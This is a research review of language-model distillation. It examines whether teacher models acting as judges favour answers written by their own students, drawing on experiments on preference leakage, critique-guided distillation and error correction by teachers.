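A teacher's preference for its own answers may also affect errors that the student did not copy. *Verification Mirage* does not identify why models favour their own answers. If the cause is a gap in knowledge that the teacher and student share, only copied errors benefit. If style is part of the cause, a teacher may also be more likely to accept the student's own errors and right answers when the student has learned to write like it. The 10.5-point preference for a model's own right answers is some evidence for a cause such as style, since a gap in knowledge would not explain it.

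Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. This suggests that a student learns most from a teacher that knows things it doesn't. The same differences in knowledge would help the teacher catch the student's mistakes, but they shrink as training succeeds.

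To show that similarity causes judges to favour a model, Goel and colleagues would need to change the model's similarity to its judge without changing its capability. Distillation changes both, but an evaluator can partly separate them by having the same teacher judge a student it trained and an equally accurate student it did not train. Research on "preference leakage" makes a similar comparison.

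## Teachers tested on their own students

Only a few experiments have had a teacher examine the work of a student it trained. The most detailed is in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, which introduces a training method called CriticOPD. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B after 80 steps of on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

### Continuing a wrong solution and criticising it

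The student attempted 900 mathematics problems once each, and the researchers picked 150 right and 150 wrong solutions at random. They cut each solution at seven points spread along its length. The teacher wrote 16 continuations from each cut and 16 more from the question alone. The table gives the share of these continuations that ended in the right answer.

| Student's solution | Number | Teacher starts from the question | Teacher starts from the last cut |
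|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 93% or more | 93% or more |
| Wrong, on a problem the teacher usually solves | 85 | 82% | 29% |
| Wrong, on a problem the teacher usually fails | 65 | 14% | 5% |

The first row shows that a long stretch of the student's text does not by itself make the teacher fail. The failures come from mistakes in the text. On the 85 wrong solutions in the second row, half of the teacher's failures repeated the student's wrong answer by the last cut.

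Yet the teacher could still point out errors in the same text when asked, without seeing the right answer. The researchers sorted the cut solutions into five groups by how often the teacher could finish them correctly. The average success rate ranged from 7% in the lowest group to 93% in the highest, but between 73% and 81% of the teacher's criticisms were valid in every group.

The two requests present the text differently, which probably explains much of the contrast. When the teacher continues a solution, the student's words appear in the teacher's own turn, as if the teacher had written them, and a language model is trained to produce text that fits what came before. A request for criticism instead presents the solution as someone else's work, with an instruction to look for faults.

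The generation-verification gap matters for on-policy distillation because the teacher grades each token as if it were continuing the text. The grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. At 132 cut points, the researchers compared a passage that continued the error with one that corrected it. The corrections scored only 0.24 per token higher on average. When the teacher was given a written critique, the difference rose to 1.47. A developer who relies on the teacher's token probabilities to flag errors would therefore be using the teacher as a generator, which is its weaker role, rather than as a verifier.

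Some training methods combine the two roles. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), the student, a command-line agent, first produces a solution. A stronger teacher then continues from the same context to verify and repair it, and the student learns from this continuation. The method uses the student's solutions because a teacher that checks only its own never demonstrates how to handle the student's kind of mistake. The CriticOPD results suggest that a teacher continuing from the student's context may also adopt the student's error. Starting with an explicit check, and running commands to test the result, should reduce that risk.

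### What the critique test leaves out

The 73% to 81% range is the precision of the teacher's criticisms, meaning the share that were valid, not the share of errors it found. Suppose 100 wrong solutions contain one error each. One teacher makes 100 criticisms, 75 of them valid, and finds 75 errors. Another makes 20 criticisms, 15 of them valid, and misses the other 85 errors. Both have a precision of 75%, but the second would be a very poor check.

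The test also used only wrong solutions. Any criticism of a correct solution is invalid, so precision depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions as well as on the teacher's skill. If a student answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the teacher made one criticism of every solution, 75% precision on the 300 wrong ones would mean that 225 of the 1,000 criticisms were valid. The teacher could reply that it saw no errors, but the researchers did not measure how often it did so on correct solutions.

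Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged which criticisms were valid. It was given the correct answer and the teacher's explanation of each supposed error. It comes from the same family as the teacher and the student, and Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models in their own family. The CriticOPD paper acknowledges that people might sometimes disagree with the judge's verdicts.

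The judge also counted criticisms of steps that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake or that repeated a wrong result. If a student writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and uses 54 in its final answer, a teacher that missed the multiplication error but objected to the final line would still get credit. That criticism is enough to reject the answer, but it helps a developer less in correcting the student.

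The critique test's biggest limitation for studying copied errors is its choice of solutions. It used 85 wrong solutions, all to problems that the teacher solved in at least half of its attempts. These contained mostly the student's own errors, which a teacher should find easiest to catch. Shared mistakes are most likely in the other 65 wrong solutions, which were to problems where the teacher failed 86% of the time. The researchers had the teacher continue these solutions but left them out of the critique test. They also did not report how often the teacher gave the same wrong answer as the student when solving these problems from scratch.

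A second run with a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, gave similar results. The teacher's success fell from 89% to 38% on the 106 wrong solutions to problems it usually solved, and between 77% and 84% of its criticisms were valid. However, at the last cut the teacher ended with the student's wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 35% for the larger student. The weaker student's errors may have been easier to recognise, as *Variation in Verification* found for weaker solvers in general. The selection of problems was the same, so this run does not test copied errors either.

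### Criticism with the answer key

The training method built on these findings gives the teacher much more help than the test did. The developer checks the student's solution against a reference answer. If the student's final answer is wrong, the teacher is told so and given the reference answer. It then writes a critique that lists the errors with a short fix for each. The student keeps its text up to the last error on the list and rewrites the rest using the critique and the right answer. The teacher grades the rewrite, also using the critique, and the student trains on those grades without seeing the critique.

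The method works well for training. With it, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.7% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. But the answer key is used to decide that an answer is wrong, which is the part of the job that matters most for residual assurance. In one analysis, the teacher criticised 163 wrong solutions this way and listed at least one usable error in 161 of them. This is unsurprising because the teacher's instructions already stated that there was an error.

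The researchers also trained students with a generic message in place of the critique, saying only that the solution contained errors and should be redone. The teacher's critique still determined where the rewrite began. These students averaged 52.9%, so about 60% of the improvement remained without the critique's content. Removing the reference answer from the student's feedback lowered the average by less than one point, but the teacher still had that answer when it wrote the critique.

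CriticOPD is good evidence that a teacher can help repair errors that somebody else has detected. CriticOPD notes that tasks without checkable answers would need a critic that judges correctness by itself. A teacher acting as that critic would have to notice a copied error unprompted, an ability the experiments do not measure.

### Teachers that choose between two students

A teacher may also favour its student without judging right and wrong. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having two teachers judge each other's students. (This is a different Li from the first author of *ErrOPD*.) GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because ordinary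 instruction training might already have included another model's text.

Two copies of a student then answered the same questions, and each teacher picked the better answer in every pair. The example below is for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

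Each teacher declares its own student the winner. The preference leakage score expresses how far this goes:

score = ½ × [(w₁ − m₁) / m₁ + (w₂ − m₂) / m₂]

Here *w₁* is the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and *m₁* is the average of its win rates under the two judges. *w₂* and *m₂* are the same quantities for the second student. GPT-4o's student has a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o judges and an average of 45.95%, a relative excess of 19.9%. For Gemini's student, the figures are 63.2% and 54.05%, an excess of 16.9%. The score is the average of the two excesses, 18.4%. It is zero if the judges agree, and negative if each favours the other's student.

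The table gives the scores for all pairs of teachers, including the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers added later. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult questions.

| Teachers | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
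| Claude and Gemini | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for some pairs and absent for others. Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, and Llama has one only when paired with Gemini. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it doesn't show which judge is biased. In the example, the 18.4% score could come entirely from Gemini's bias, even if GPT-4o's verdicts were perfectly fair. To assess each judge's bias separately, three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their judgements, Gemini favoured its student most and Llama least.

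The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The direction stayed the same for this pair, but the exact sizes mean little.

### How the preference reaches the student

The score depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. With Mistral as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, training on the teachers' answers gave an average score of 23.6% across the two sets of questions. Training on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and showing the student four of the teacher's answers as examples, without training, gave −2.7%. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and Li, Sun and colleagues found no share below which it disappeared.

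A teacher's preference can pass through an intermediate model. The researchers had the trained Mistral students write answers to new prompts, trained fresh copies of Mistral on those answers, and asked the original teachers to judge these new students. The score was 22.3%, almost as high as for direct students. A developer who distils one student from another should therefore not treat the first teacher as an independent judge.

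Smaller students generally produced higher scores. The average score was 26.8% for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 student and 23.4% for the eight-billion one. Among Qwen2.5 students, it peaked at 35.4% for the three-billion model and was lower for both smaller and larger ones. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models pick up mainly what the teacher repeats most often, such as its formatting, but they did not test this directly.

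The teachers did not seem to recognise their students' answers. Asked whether one of their students had written a given answer, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When they had to pick their student's answer out of two, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. Llama's score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have detected a difference between the answers but used it to pick the wrong one, although Li, Sun and colleagues treat all of these results as roughly random.

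A small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A teacher can therefore favour its student's writing without knowing whose it is, so telling it to be impartial may not help. When the researchers tried such a warning, a related measure of bias rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.3.

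Another model also rewrote the answers to remove features of style, format or wording before they were judged. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score by only about four points, from 18.8%. Style and format therefore seem to cause part of the preference. This supports the suspicion that a teacher may judge everything its student writes more leniently, including its errors.

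### Preference and the acceptance of mistakes

A teacher's choice between two answers doesn't indicate whether either one is correct. The leakage score would be the same if both were correct or both were wrong, so it cannot substitute for a false acceptance rate. A teacher might prefer its student's clearly written answers and still reject every copied error it was asked to grade.

The results by question type limit how far the scores apply to marking. Leakage was smallest in mathematics, which has definite answers, and larger in writing and programming. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the surrounding text and the conclusion agree that subjective questions show more leakage.) A low score in mathematics means that the two teachers mostly agreed on which answer was better, but both could be wrong if they shared the same mistake.

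The nearest that Li, Sun and colleagues come to measuring mistakes is a test against human preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge and answers from students such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which learned from GPT models. They calculated

error bias = (share of the other side's wins that the judge gave to the target) − (share of the target's wins that the judge gave to the other side)

where people decided who won. The result was 17.8, so the judge's errors leaned towards the target. But the paper describes the comparison in two ways. The main text says only that one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. An appendix says that the other came from GPT-4 itself, with GPT-4 as the target, in which case the figure would measure a preference for the teacher's own writing over its student's.

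Adjusting the judge's scores using similar, previously judged cases reduced the error bias to 7.3, the best result of five remedies. Paraphrasing instead raised the bias to 18.7. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that removing style and format reduced leakage, but the two tests used different judges, answers and measures, so neither result disproves the other.

All the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges might be fairer, or their resemblance to their students might matter more, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

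### Corrections that skip the teacher's failures

When a distillation method relies on the teacher to correct the student's errors, the teacher can only correct what it can solve. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) sample the student five times on each mathematics problem. They sort its failures by error rate, the share of the five answers that are wrong, and error consistency, the share of the wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer.

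Suppose the right answer is 15. A student that answers 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15 has an error rate of 0.8 and a consistency of 1, which Zhu and colleagues call a stubborn error. A student that answers 12, 9, 14, 12 and 15 has the same error rate but a consistency of 0.5, which makes the error inconsistent. If only one or two of the five answers are wrong, the error is sporadic. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then writes five corrected solutions suited to the type of error, and the student trains on a correct one that it could plausibly have written.

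A program discards every correction whose final answer doesn't match the answer key. If it discards all five corrections for a problem, it drops the problem from the training data. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the data can be no better than the teacher's competence allows. For the Llama 3.1 8B student, the program dropped 322 of 63,062 problems, about 0.5%.

That small figure greatly understates how often the teacher would go wrong without the correct answer, which its prompt included. The dropped problems are those on which the teacher could not produce a matching solution even when given the answer. Zhu and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the teacher saw only the question and retried until it was right. It eventually solved all the remaining problems, but they do not report how many attempts it needed.

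The filter keeps the teacher's wrong answers out of the student's training data because it passes only solutions with the right final answer, although the student might still learn faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. Without an answer key, the teacher would have to filter its own corrections, and it could replace a student's right answer with an error it makes consistently.

The drawback is that training removes errors the teacher can correct and leaves those it cannot. If the student already shares some of the errors the teacher cannot correct, perhaps because both models learned from the same texts, these will make up more of its remaining mistakes. The teacher's overall false acceptance rate would then rise, as in the 1,000-answer example. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this happens with their students. They did find that their method trailed a rival on MATH, the harder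 of their two main benchmarks, and suggest that the filter may leave too few corrections for difficult problems.

Their study also includes a rare audit of how well a teacher locates a student's error. In 50 randomly chosen cases, the teacher correctly identified the first wrong step in the reasoning in 44 (88%), placed it too early in four and too late in two. A sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 76% to 94%. The teacher had the right answer and an indication that the student's was wrong. The researchers collected the student's errors before training on the teacher's corrections, so the errors did not come from this teacher.

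### No direct measurement of copied errors

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a teacher accepts errors that its student copied from it. Li and colleagues' *ErrOPD* and *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* studied the copying but did not have a teacher mark its student's work. The closest substitute is still the self-acceptance odds from medical images, which come from models judging their own answers.

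*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a preliminary evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, includes a good check for whether a Claude judge favours models trained on text that Claude wrote. The paper compares the Claude judge's scores with those of a control judge, and reports a bias only if the difference is in the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A related check tests whether judges favour students from their own model family. Its main control is a Gemma model, because neither student belongs to the Gemma family.

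A control judge separates a teacher's own leniency from the general difficulty of the answers, which the leakage score cannot do. The check compares scores given without an answer key, however, so it could show that a teacher is generous to its students but not whether it is also generous to their mistakes. Measuring that would take a similar control judge, an answer key and a set of errors known to have come from the teacher. The errors that *ErrOPD* planted in its teachers could serve as that set.
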